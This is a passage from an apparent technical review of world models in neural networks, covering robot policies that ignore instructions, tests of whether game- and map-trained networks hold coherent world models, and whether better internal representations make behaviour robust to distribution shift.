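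Zhang and colleagues then measured how much each route changed the predicted movement, strengthened the effect of the image route and subtracted the effect of the direct route. On a wider set of ten tasks with moved objects, π0.5 reached the target 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and completed the task 40.8% of the time, up from 16.6%. Success on the ordinary tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. This method uses no masks, so its results are better evidence than the edits to OpenWAM that a policy can have usable information about the target and still act on something else.

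"Used but outweighed" is therefore the better explanation for many of π0.5's failures, but it doesn't cover every policy. In the older π0, blocking either route never led the gripper to the moved object, and attention from the object's name did not follow the object to its new position. π0 probably lacks a usable representation of where the named object is, so it can make the same mistake as π0.5 for a different reason. Even within π0.5, the correction helped with soup and butter but not with BBQ sauce.

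The competing habit also differs between policies. When Zhang and colleagues kept the scene fixed but requested a different object, three VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the scene's usual target. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training. This complicates Jiang and colleagues' result for π0.5. If the usual target stands where the requested object stood in training, an arm that picks up the usual target may be responding to the new instruction but using an outdated location.

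### Predicting video

Learning to predict the future did not prevent these failures. FastWAM and LingBot-VA went for the old target even more often than π0.5, and OpenWAM rarely completed a new task before its extra training. One would expect this from the inequality in *APT*. If each training scene comes with only one task, and so one kind of future, a network can predict both the video and the movements without using the instruction.

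Ji and colleagues also studied Motus, another WAM, with 87 sets of instructions that shared a scene. Changing the instruction detectably changed behaviour in only six. In those six, copying the video activations from a run with the other instruction transferred almost the entire effect to the movements. The instruction can therefore influence the arm through the internal prediction, but training has to favour predictions that depend on the instruction. An accurate transition model could predict what will happen if the arm picks up either the tomato sauce or the milk, but the robot would still need the instruction to choose between them.

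## Can a model perform well with an incoherent world model?

A model trained on sequences of moves can predict legal moves without working out the world they take place in, just as a robot can complete familiar tasks while ignoring its instructions. In this section, a world model means a state representation and a transition model. It is coherent if it gives the same answers about a situation regardless of how that situation came about.

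A common test of such models is whether the next step they predict is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show why this test is weak. Players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because a column is closed only once it is full. A model that correctly identifies the legal steps in every state must have the correct rules, but a nearly perfect score guarantees much less, since the few errors may fall in the positions where the rules matter.

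### Two tests on a map of four junctions

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. The compression test checks whether a model permits the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the permitted continuations differ when the histories lead to different states. Both tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which implies that for any two genuinely different states of a finite system, some sequence of steps is valid from one but not the other.

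Suppose four junctions stand at the corners of a square. Two-way streets run along three sides, but not along the north side.

| Junction | Corner | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | northwest | south to C |
| B | northeast | south to D |
| C | southwest | north to A, east to D |
| D | southeast | north to B, west to C |

Every ride starts at C. A model that stores only the last move could learn from long random drives how often each move follows another. After a move north, the next move is always south. After a move south, it is north half the time, east a quarter of the time and west a quarter of the time. The model's top choice is then north, which is legal at both C and D. After a move east or west, both moves to which the model gives any probability are legal. Its top choice is therefore always legal, even though it cannot distinguish C from D after a move south.

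Longer continuations reveal the problem. Following Vafa and colleagues, count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%.

| Moves from C | Junction reached | Legal continuations | Continuations the model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | A | south, then north or east | south, then north, east or west |
| east, north | B | south, then north or west | south, then north, east or west |
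| east, west | C | north or east | north or east |
| north, south | C | north or east | north, east or west |

The model fails the distinction test on A and B. A taxi can go south and then east from A but not from B, yet the model accepts the same continuations from both. It fails the compression test on the two routes to C, because it accepts a move west after only one of them.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

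Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on networks trained to continue taxi routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each route lists a start, a destination and a series of turns. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. The largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters. In the table, "Distinction" is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network recognised. The last three columns give the share of routes that remained valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

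| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Its routes averaged about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would affect roughly a third of the routes, which is about the share that failed. One forced turn therefore seems to have usually been enough to make a route fail. The location probe's 91% accuracy would not have led anyone to expect this.

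The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

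Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Researchers have probed and edited the board representation of the network trained on random games. That network scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on distinction. The network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when random moves replaced 10% of its own. Championship games rarely include the positions that bad moves lead to, just as shortest routes rarely include wrong turns.

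Language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it passed the compression test just 21% of the time. It often accepted a new clue after one set of clues but rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

### A wrong map or a lost driver?

A network can produce an impossible turn because its internal map is wrong or because it tracks its position incorrectly on an accurate map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk network and found mostly position-tracking errors.

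The researchers found a direction in the activations for each junction. For 99.6% of junctions, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy on new data. They then edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the junctions they could test, the next move led to the destination from the new position in at least one case. The network also encodes the streets. For 76.6% of streets, when the researchers inserted a junction's direction and then supplied a move, the direction for the correct next junction grew most. This is evidence that the network represents how moves change the taxi's position, as well as the position itself.

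The network represents thousands of junctions in a small part of its activations, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another junction can dominate, and the network then treats an illegal turn as legal. This happens mostly late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. Removing the interference from other junctions cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

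Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same junction, 94 of which failed the compression test. They could decode the correct junction at the end of both routes in every pair. When they moved the destination farther away and kept the routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score can therefore result from a difficult journey ahead rather than confusion about the current position.

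The reply is convincing for the random-walk network, which was already the most robust of the three. It doesn't cover the networks trained on shortest routes, which detours affected far more. Illegal turns also still matter, because they fail a passenger who asked for the airport, whatever the network represents. But the reply shows that poor behaviour is weak evidence about what a network represents, as Lu and colleagues' proof about failed goals also implied.

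Training can make a network represent different histories of the same state more similarly. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several steps ahead. This made the activations for histories with the same future more similar, but it could also create false shortcuts. After seeing only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, a simple model strengthened the link from A to D, because both C and D lead to E. They therefore also trained the predictions to match the network's own later activations. On street-like maps with 100 junctions, the average similarity between histories with the same position and goal rose from 0.22 to 0.38. They report more legal routes and better resistance to disturbances on the Manhattan data too.

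### Learning something new about the same world

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked whether a trained network relies on the true state when it learns a new task. They call their method an "inductive bias probe", but it does not read activations. For a game such as Othello, it has these steps:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move orders leading to the same board share a label.
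2. Fine-tune the trained network on 100 labelled examples.
3. See which labels it gives to other move orders.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

A network that tends to generalise by board should give the same label to any two move orders that produce the same board, and should not consistently give matching labels to different boards. Each tendency has a score, where 1 means perfect behaviour and 0 means an uninformative model.

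The simplest test world was a row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares it to a row of lily pads, with a frog that jumps between them and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". Networks did well with two or three positions and worse as the row grew longer.

A transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on Othello chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards, while a copy without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the network more likely to generalise by board. The trained network was worse at separating boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work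 out which moves are legal.

Other results in the same study are more favourable. Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when the new task was to identify which colour had more discs. It also helped on two other tasks that depend on the board. Random labels are an unusually hard test because similar boards can have unrelated labels. The network can use what it learned about the board for some new tasks, even though it does not treat each board as a single unit.

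In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they searched for a formula to describe the forces it predicted in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law all five times.

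In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. The researchers gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stabilise their predictions. With a history of 100 positions, the networks encoded the shape of the orbit, as in Kepler's description of planets moving in ellipses. A linear probe recovered the shape with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force reached 0.999.

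These results come only from probes, without interventions, so they don't show whether the networks use the information the probes found. If they do, a network without Newton's model may still have a coherent model of another kind. The network with the longer history also made better predictions. An ellipse is enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but predicting what would happen if the Sun became twice as heavy requires something closer to Newton's law.

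### Searching for illegal moves

Random detours may miss a model's weak points. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them directly in chess. They call a model sound if it never predicts an illegal continuation after a legal sequence of moves. They looked for counterexamples by having an opponent play white and always choose the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. They tested 24 small networks of 86 million parameters each, and none was sound.

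One chess network, trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary tests. An adversarial opponent caused an error in 97% of games. The error was an illegal move in about 45% of games, and in the other games with errors the network wrongly predicted that the game had ended. An opponent that moved at random caused an error in 67% of games, but an illegal move in only 9%. Some of the networks' failures also came from games running longer than any in training, and these failures are weak evidence about whether the networks learned the rules of chess.

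Networks trained on skilled games looked safer when play began from familiar openings. The opponent defeated one trained on 16 million human games about 39% of the time from those openings, but 86% of the time after 60 random opening moves. Predicting good moves had kept the network in familiar positions, where it had less opportunity to break the rules.

Accurate board probes did not mean that a network was sound. Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to predict the board and the next move together. On large datasets, the board probes became almost 100% accurate, but the networks were barely harder to defeat. The researchers also tried an opponent that chose moves to confuse the board probe. For the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, the board that the probe decoded was still accurate enough to rule out 86% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked the network into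 making.

They conclude that the decoded board has little causal connection with the network's moves. That is too strong for chess networks in general, because they probed only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. When Karvonen edited the board representation in a different chess network, its moves did change. They also argue that the changes that would improve the probe are nearly perpendicular to those that would improve move prediction. This adds little, because random directions among 768 activations are also nearly perpendicular. Their narrower finding, that a network can play illegal moves even when a probe decodes the board correctly, is well supported.

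### Do the results apply to larger models?

Most of these networks are small and learned from one kind of sequence. A language model learns from street directions, maps and descriptions of cities, and any of these might correct errors learned from the others. Keyon Vafa, who led both studies, told MIT that the question about AI systems was "have they done it so far?" rather than what they could eventually do.

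The 2025 study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten force values, but wasn't told that the values were forces, and had to predict the missing values. Most of their predictions were poor. But a model that can apply Newton's law when asked could still fail this test, because it requires recognising a hidden quantity from a few numbers.

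*From Word to World* (2025) tested how accurately large models predict the next state of a simulated environment. In SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 57% accurate, rising to 73% when it was given three examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with more open-ended responses, the accuracy of models given a few examples levelled off in the mid-50s.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write world models as programs. Of the 134 game programs that ran properly, 28 matched the reference exactly. The main error was adding structure that the reference lacked. One program by Claude Opus 5 had 101 states and almost no overlap with the reference. In open-ended situations, every program by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran, but the two models' programs differed on basics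 such as chance, which Claude's usually included and GPT-5.6 Sol's rarely did.

These results show that a program can pass a basic check, in this case that it runs, and still be wrong in many ways. They do not show that large models have incoherent internal world models, because a program that differs from the reference can still be coherent, and a model may write down something other than what it uses when it acts.

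People's mental maps are distorted too. Many people place Reno, Nevada, to the east of San Diego, although it lies to the west. They still find their way, partly because they can read road signs and notice when a street is closed. The taxi networks had only a list of turns and no such feedback, so their illegal turns may overstate how much an incoherent map would hinder an agent that can look around. This is essentially Brooks's defence, and it has the same limit, because an agent can't learn what an action will do just by looking around.

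### When a partial model is enough

An agent may need to model only the parts of the world its work involves. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) made this precise in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* by adapting the theorem of Richens and colleagues. An action is afforded in a state if taking it there reliably does what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is afforded when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. They proved that an agent competent at sequences of afforded actions must encode a transition model for those actions, but the result doesn't cover other actions.

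The theorem allows the agent to fall short of the best possible success rate by up to ζ, and to miss even that standard on a share of tasks below δ. For tasks of up to n steps, the typical error of the recovered probabilities is

φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) )

With n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, φ is about 0.055. If δ is 0.01, the chance that an error exceeds 0.105 is below 0.1%. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the agent's goals as "language-conditioned", but the proof uses formal tasks, so it does not cover how the agent interprets a request.

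They also tried the idea with a language model that planned how to move three blocks close together. When it considered every action, it found no successful plan in four attempts and did not finish within ten steps. When it first listed the afforded actions and considered only those, it found a plan after 2.75 attempts on average and finished in about five steps. Ignoring most of the world made planning easier, but the list may omit an action the task requires, in which case the planner never succeeds. They address this by giving the omitted actions a small chance of being tried.

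### Requests that expose an incoherent model

A model can perform well on ordinary tasks without a coherent world model. The network trained on shortest routes found its way across Manhattan almost every time, but it could not reliably continue after a wrong turn. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because once a task includes detours, the network falls far below the competence that the theorem assumes.

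An agent could similarly tidy folders on the shared drive for months by following habits that fit the usual order of events. A request to finish a job that a colleague has half undone breaks that order, as a detour does. The files may be in a familiar arrangement, but the agent may treat them differently because an unfamiliar sequence of events led to it.

Other requests depend on differences that don't matter in routine work. The same commands may work in two folders even though only one has a backup. An agent that represents the two folders as the same, as the Othello network tends to do with boards that have the same legal moves, will list, rename and move files in both without trouble. But it will go wrong when asked to free up space without losing anything.

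An agent has more chances to lose track of its progress in a long job, even if its model of the drive is good. It needs more than a record of past operations to answer questions about changes that have never happened. If someone else can choose the file names or the order of events, a low average error rate gives little protection, because that person can search for the rare case in which the agent deletes the wrong file.

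## Do better representations make behaviour more robust to distribution shift?

The hypothesis is that the more accurately an agent represents its situation, the better it behaves in conditions that differ from its training. On the shared drive, for example, the rule about Word documents fails when somebody saves a report as plain text, but a representation of which files are only copies should still work, because changing the format doesn't create a second copy. A theorem supports one direction of this link. The experiments are harder to interpret, because a network can behave worse under a shift while its representation stays as good as before.

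The experiments also differ in what they can establish. Measuring representations and behaviour can show only that the two are correlated. Changing the training shows how that change affects behaviour, but it may alter more than the representation. To isolate the representation's contribution, researchers have to change either the representation or how the network uses it, while holding the other fixed.

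### What robustness requires

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. It predicts what happens when somebody changes a variable from outside, which a correlation alone can't do. Suppose files in the archive folder usually have backups. This could be because the backup program copies whatever is in the archive, or because staff archive only files that already have backups. If a colleague moves a report without a backup into the archive, it gains one only in the first case.

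In the theorem, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the best possible expected score minus its own expected score. A shift changes one or more variables, each by a rule that depends only on that variable's value, such as fixing it at one value or moving every object ten centimetres to the left. Random mixtures of these changes also count as shifts. The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't train in the new conditions.

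Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the score, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk. They also assume that the best policy varies with conditions, and they exclude a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If an agent is optimal under every such shift, its decisions reveal the whole causal model of the variables that influence the score. If its regret is at most δ, they reveal an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The approximate model may omit weak causal links.

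The proof relies on finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose that deleting a file scores 1 if a copy exists and −4 if none does, and keeping it scores 0. The best policy is to delete when the chance of a copy is above 80%. An experimenter tells the agent that the nightly backup is on, but that with probability q somebody has since removed any copy. If the backup produces a copy 95% of the time, an optimal agent stops deleting the file when q reaches about 0.16, because 0.95 × (1 − q) has then fallen to 0.8. The experimenter can recover the backup's success rate from that value of q by calculating 0.8/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.95. Repeating the test with the backup off shows whether the backup affects the chance of a copy. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may flip anywhere between a 78% and an 82% chance of a copy, so the estimate could be anything from 0.93 to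 0.97.

An agent without an adequate causal model must do badly under some of these shifts, though perhaps not under any it will meet. Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to calculate good decisions for every such shift. But an agent with the model might not do the calculation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network with a good representation will behave well. This theorem, like the later one about competent agents, concerns information in the agent's policy, so it would apply equally to a giant lookup table.

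Two of its limits matter for following instructions. A long job on the drive breaks the assumption about decisions, because each deletion changes what later steps face. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to such cases. They also note that some shifts, such as the arrival of new variables, are not naturally changes to existing ones. A drive with more folders than any in training would be such a shift.

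### Planners that know the legal moves

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) tested a shift that adds new objects. It fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build a required stack. The arm can't lift a block that has another on top. The model reads the starting position and the goal, then writes a whole plan. Here a world model means a state representation and information about which moves are legal.

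All the training problems had three to five blocks. Emami and colleagues compared three kinds of training plan, with the same number of each:

- **Random walks** are short sequences of randomly chosen legal moves. Wherever the walk ends becomes the goal.
- **Walks without repeats** are also random, but never return to an earlier position.
- **Efficient plans** come from a conventional planning program and lead directly to the goal.

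They then measured whether each model gave every legal next move a higher probability than every illegal one, and tested the models on problems with six to ten blocks. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | All legal moves ranked first, 3–5 blocks | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 8 blocks | Plans with no illegal move, 6 blocks |
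|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% | 53% |
| Efficient plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% | 64% |

The model that ranked legal moves best in familiar problems reached no goals in larger ones. The two results differ partly because a model scores higher on the ranking test if it gives some probability to pointless moves. In a random walk, any legal move may come next, so a model trained on random walks learns to give them all some probability. In an efficient plan, a legal but useless move never comes next, so training on such plans doesn't teach a model to rank it above an illegal one. A model can therefore plan very well and still score 9% on the ranking test. Removing repeats from the walks has a similar but milder effect, because the training plans then leave out legal moves that undo earlier ones.

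The other part is that larger problems require a long series of useful moves. Random walks often double back, for example by picking up a block and putting it down again. In a sample of walks of up to 11 steps, Emami and colleagues found that the median walk had only 80% as many distinct positions as steps. The goals in this training data therefore tended to be close to the start. With six blocks, 72% of this model's plans contained no illegal move, more than for either of the other models, but none reached the goal. The model seems to have learned to make legal moves but not to reach a distant goal.

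More generally, Emami and colleagues suggest that random walks differ most from the test problems. They also found that this model's probabilities for legal moves fell sharply when they added blocks. This drop can't be the whole explanation, since most of the model's six-block plans were still legal.

Linear probes that predicted whether a move was legal reached F1 scores near 1.0 in the middle and later layers of all three models. (F1 combines the share of legal moves that a probe finds with the share of its "legal" answers that are right, which is useful here because often more than 90% of moves are illegal.) The scores stayed high on problems with six to ten blocks, even for the model that reached no goals. Replacing random walks with walks that never repeat a position raised success at six blocks from 0% to 53%, but the probe scores did not predict this improvement.

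This is good evidence that a high probe score for one fact doesn't guarantee robust behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models represented larger problems well. Emami and colleagues restricted their internal analyses to plans without illegal moves. In familiar problems this excludes very few plans, but at ten blocks only 4% of plans from the model trained on walks without repeats were fully legal. If the same restriction applied there, that model's probes were tested only on that 4%. Many of the answers can also be predicted from the previous move. For example, after the arm picks up a block, every further pick-up is illegal. A baseline that uses only the previous move would help to interpret the scores.

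Legality is also the wrong fact to probe for when explaining missed goals, because a goal in Blocksworld is a set of statements about which block is on which. When Emami and colleagues probed the model trained on random walks for the puzzle's state, they could read perfectly whether the arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which. A better representation of those positions might well have helped the model reach its goals. The researchers made no interventions, so it is also unclear whether the planners use the legality information that the probes found.

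The difference between 53% and 59% means little, because results for the model trained on efficient plans had a standard deviation of 27 points across runs. At ten blocks, all three models almost always failed, with success rates of 0%, 0% and 6%.

### A worse representation or less informative data?

When a probe score falls under a shift, the network may be representing the fact less well, or the new inputs may contain less evidence of it. *How High Is 0.6?* separates these explanations by training small networks on a statistical task for which the probe score's floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly.

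Each input is a simulated meta-analysis, a set of studies that all estimate the same effect. The input gives each study's estimate and its sampling variance σ², the uncertainty due to the study's limited size. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a hidden variance τ². To estimate the average effect, the network should give each study a weight of 1/(σ² + τ²). If two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4, the first should get four times the weight of the second when τ² is 0, but only 1.6 times when τ² is 0.4. The network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

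The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight. In the training data, real differences between studies caused most of the scatter, and sampling variance made up a median of 31% of the variance. In the shifted data, its share was 71%. These are the results for the largest network, which had 794,000 parameters:

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
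| Floor, from the sampling variances alone | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling, from the full input | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe score fell mainly because the ceiling fell. When sampling variance dominates, the scatter contains little information about τ², so no network could recover much from it. The network still encoded about four-fifths of what was available beyond the floor. A probe for τ² itself gave the same result. Its raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but its share of headroom barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. Conditional probing would have been misleading here because it has a baseline but no ceiling. The gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which looks like the representation getting worse.

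Behaviour still deteriorated, with prediction error rising 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest network, which had not reliably learned the task. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because even an ideal method that is told τ² does worse on the shifted data. The networks' error was within 3% of the ideal method's on familiar data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times as large on shifted data. Together, these figures suggest that the ideal method's own error rose about sixfold.

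Knowing τ² gives the ideal method only a small advantage when sampling variance dominates, because τ² then has less effect on the weights. The extra error more likely comes from how the networks combine the estimates, which the probes did not test. A stable representation of the weights was therefore not enough for stable predictions.

Training an agent to represent folder listings better won't fix its behaviour if the listings on a new drive no longer contain the evidence it needs.

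### Accurate predictions and successful plans

Similarly, a transition model that predicts more accurately might be expected to produce better plans. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. A planner tries out sequences of actions inside a learned transition model, then carries out the first part of the sequence with the best predicted result.

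The researchers ran 256 trials at each of four levels of shift, from the training data to random movements in scenes with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error was higher under stronger shifts, but within each level the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped in both transition models they examined.

One possible reason is that a planner only has to choose between action sequences. If a model overestimates the final distance to the goal by 5 centimetres for every sequence, the planner still picks the best one. If another model is wrong by half a centimetre about the best sequence alone, the planner may pick a different one. The first model has a much larger average error, but only the second can cause a mistake.

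Changes that have no effect on the physics also caused failures. Planning with LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time in unaltered scenes, 12% when the agent had a different colour and 6% when the background had a different colour. The block moves the same way whatever the background colour, so a transition model that worked with true positions would not have been affected. The failures probably arose in the step from the image to a state representation. DINO-WM, which uses image features from a large pretrained network, was less sensitive to the agent's colour. Its success rate fell only from 20% to 18%, but it was already low.

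### Changing the training

The planner study suggests that the range of situations in the training data matters. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models used as explicit transition models, which take an action in a text environment and write out what happens next. The researchers let an agent act in the predicted world, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment.

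One transition model of SciWorld, the simulation of science experiments, was trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent whose runs were in neither training set, the ratio was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. Weak agents take many actions that a strong agent never would, so GPT-4o's runs contain few examples of what those actions do.

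The benefit varied among the other three agents that contributed no training data: the ratio rose for GPT-4-turbo, stayed the same for GPT-4.1 and fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini's large improvement corresponds to a small change in success, from 6% to 10% of tasks. Across all four unfamiliar agents, the average success of replayed actions barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Broader data seems to help mainly where the narrower data had left a gap.

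Li and colleagues also found that their transition models for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, worked well with room layouts and room types that were absent from training. The models received a full description of each room at the start, so they didn't have to guess what was in it. In WebShop, where much remains hidden, the ratio for GPT-4o was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when the researchers supplied real search results. As in the meta-analysis task, the problem was missing information, which better use of the existing input could not have replaced.

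Another approach is to train a network to predict the future as well as to act. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of adding this objective to the same robot policy. In all four, the network learns to predict features of upcoming camera images, but the designs differ in whether the prediction happens within the policy's main network or in a separate module that passes information to the part that controls the arm.

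| Test | Success without prediction | Success with prediction, range of four designs |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, all shifts | 71.8% | 72.9–76.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus, moved camera | 48.2% | 54.4–59.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered instructions | 91.4% | 88.5–91.6% |
| RoboTwin, scenes like those in training | 52.3% | 60.7–64.7% |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 12.7% | 11.8–14.8% |
| Real robot | 45.0% | 56.3–73.8% |

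All four designs raised the average score on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with distribution shifts, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. The largest gains came with visual changes such as a moved camera. When the instructions were altered, the best design barely improved and the worst lost 2.9 points, so these results give little support to the idea that predicting the future helps a policy follow instructions. On RoboTwin, prediction helped a lot in familiar scenes but very little in randomised ones, where two of the designs did slightly worse than the original policy.

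The effect also depended on the starting network. Ma and colleagues added prediction to π0.5, which already had extensive robot training. The design that trains the policy's own visual activations lowered success in randomised scenes from 46.4% to 41.0%, while a design with a separate prediction module raised it to 49.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the first design distorted useful features π0.5 already had.

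These comparisons show that the training objective can cause a change in robustness. In a further control, learning to predict helped more than the extra parameters and inputs that came with it. But the comparisons measure only success rates, so they don't establish that the policies did better because they represented the scene more accurately.

### Good features, badly weighted

The clearest experiment on the link between representations and robustness is an older one that kept the representation fixed in image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. A standard classifier can do well by using the background, but this fails when the background doesn't match the bird, as in a picture of a duck on dry land.

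Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that such classifiers still learn to recognise the birds. One network trained on pictures whose background always matched the bird was right only 38.4% of the time on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it was right 94% of the time on whichever of the two kinds of bird it recognised less well, about as often as a network trained on balanced pictures.

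Suppose the network's last layer computes a weighted sum of two features, bird type and background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the weights are 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a duck on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird. If the weights were 2 and 0, the same features would give a score of 2, and the network would correctly call it a waterbird.

Kirichenko and colleagues made this kind of correction by replacing the last layer and keeping the rest of the network frozen. They trained the new layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly better than a leading method that trained the whole network to raise that accuracy. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because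 the background had been a useful clue in typical pictures.

The new last layer is in effect a linear probe connected to the output, so in this case the network acted on the information a probe could decode. Because nothing else changed, the experiment shows that the original failure came from how the last layer weighted the features, not from missing information. A robot fails in the same way when its habit outweighs its instruction, but here the researchers could correct the failure without supplying the answer for each new picture.

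In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues joined a simple image of a digit to a harder image of a car or a truck, so that the digit perfectly predicted the label during training. A linear readout then could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. Reweighting features in the last layer only helps if the network has encoded the relevant feature in a form that layer can use.

Retraining the last layer is only a partial remedy even for images. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet classifier based 21.4% of its decisions on shape before retraining and 34.0% after. A network trained in full on images without reliable texture based 81.4% of its decisions on shape. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's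 accuracy, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues.

The method might do little for the Blocksworld planners, since relying more on legality would not help them choose between legal moves. It needs examples in which the misleading cue fails, so somebody has to suspect the cue first. A team that had noticed the agent's rule about Word documents could retrain the agent's last layer on a folder of plain-text reports and worthless Word files. If the activations encode which files are only copies, that might be enough to correct this rule, but it would not protect the files from another shortcut that still works on the retraining examples.

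## Does a model that represents what the user wants also do it?

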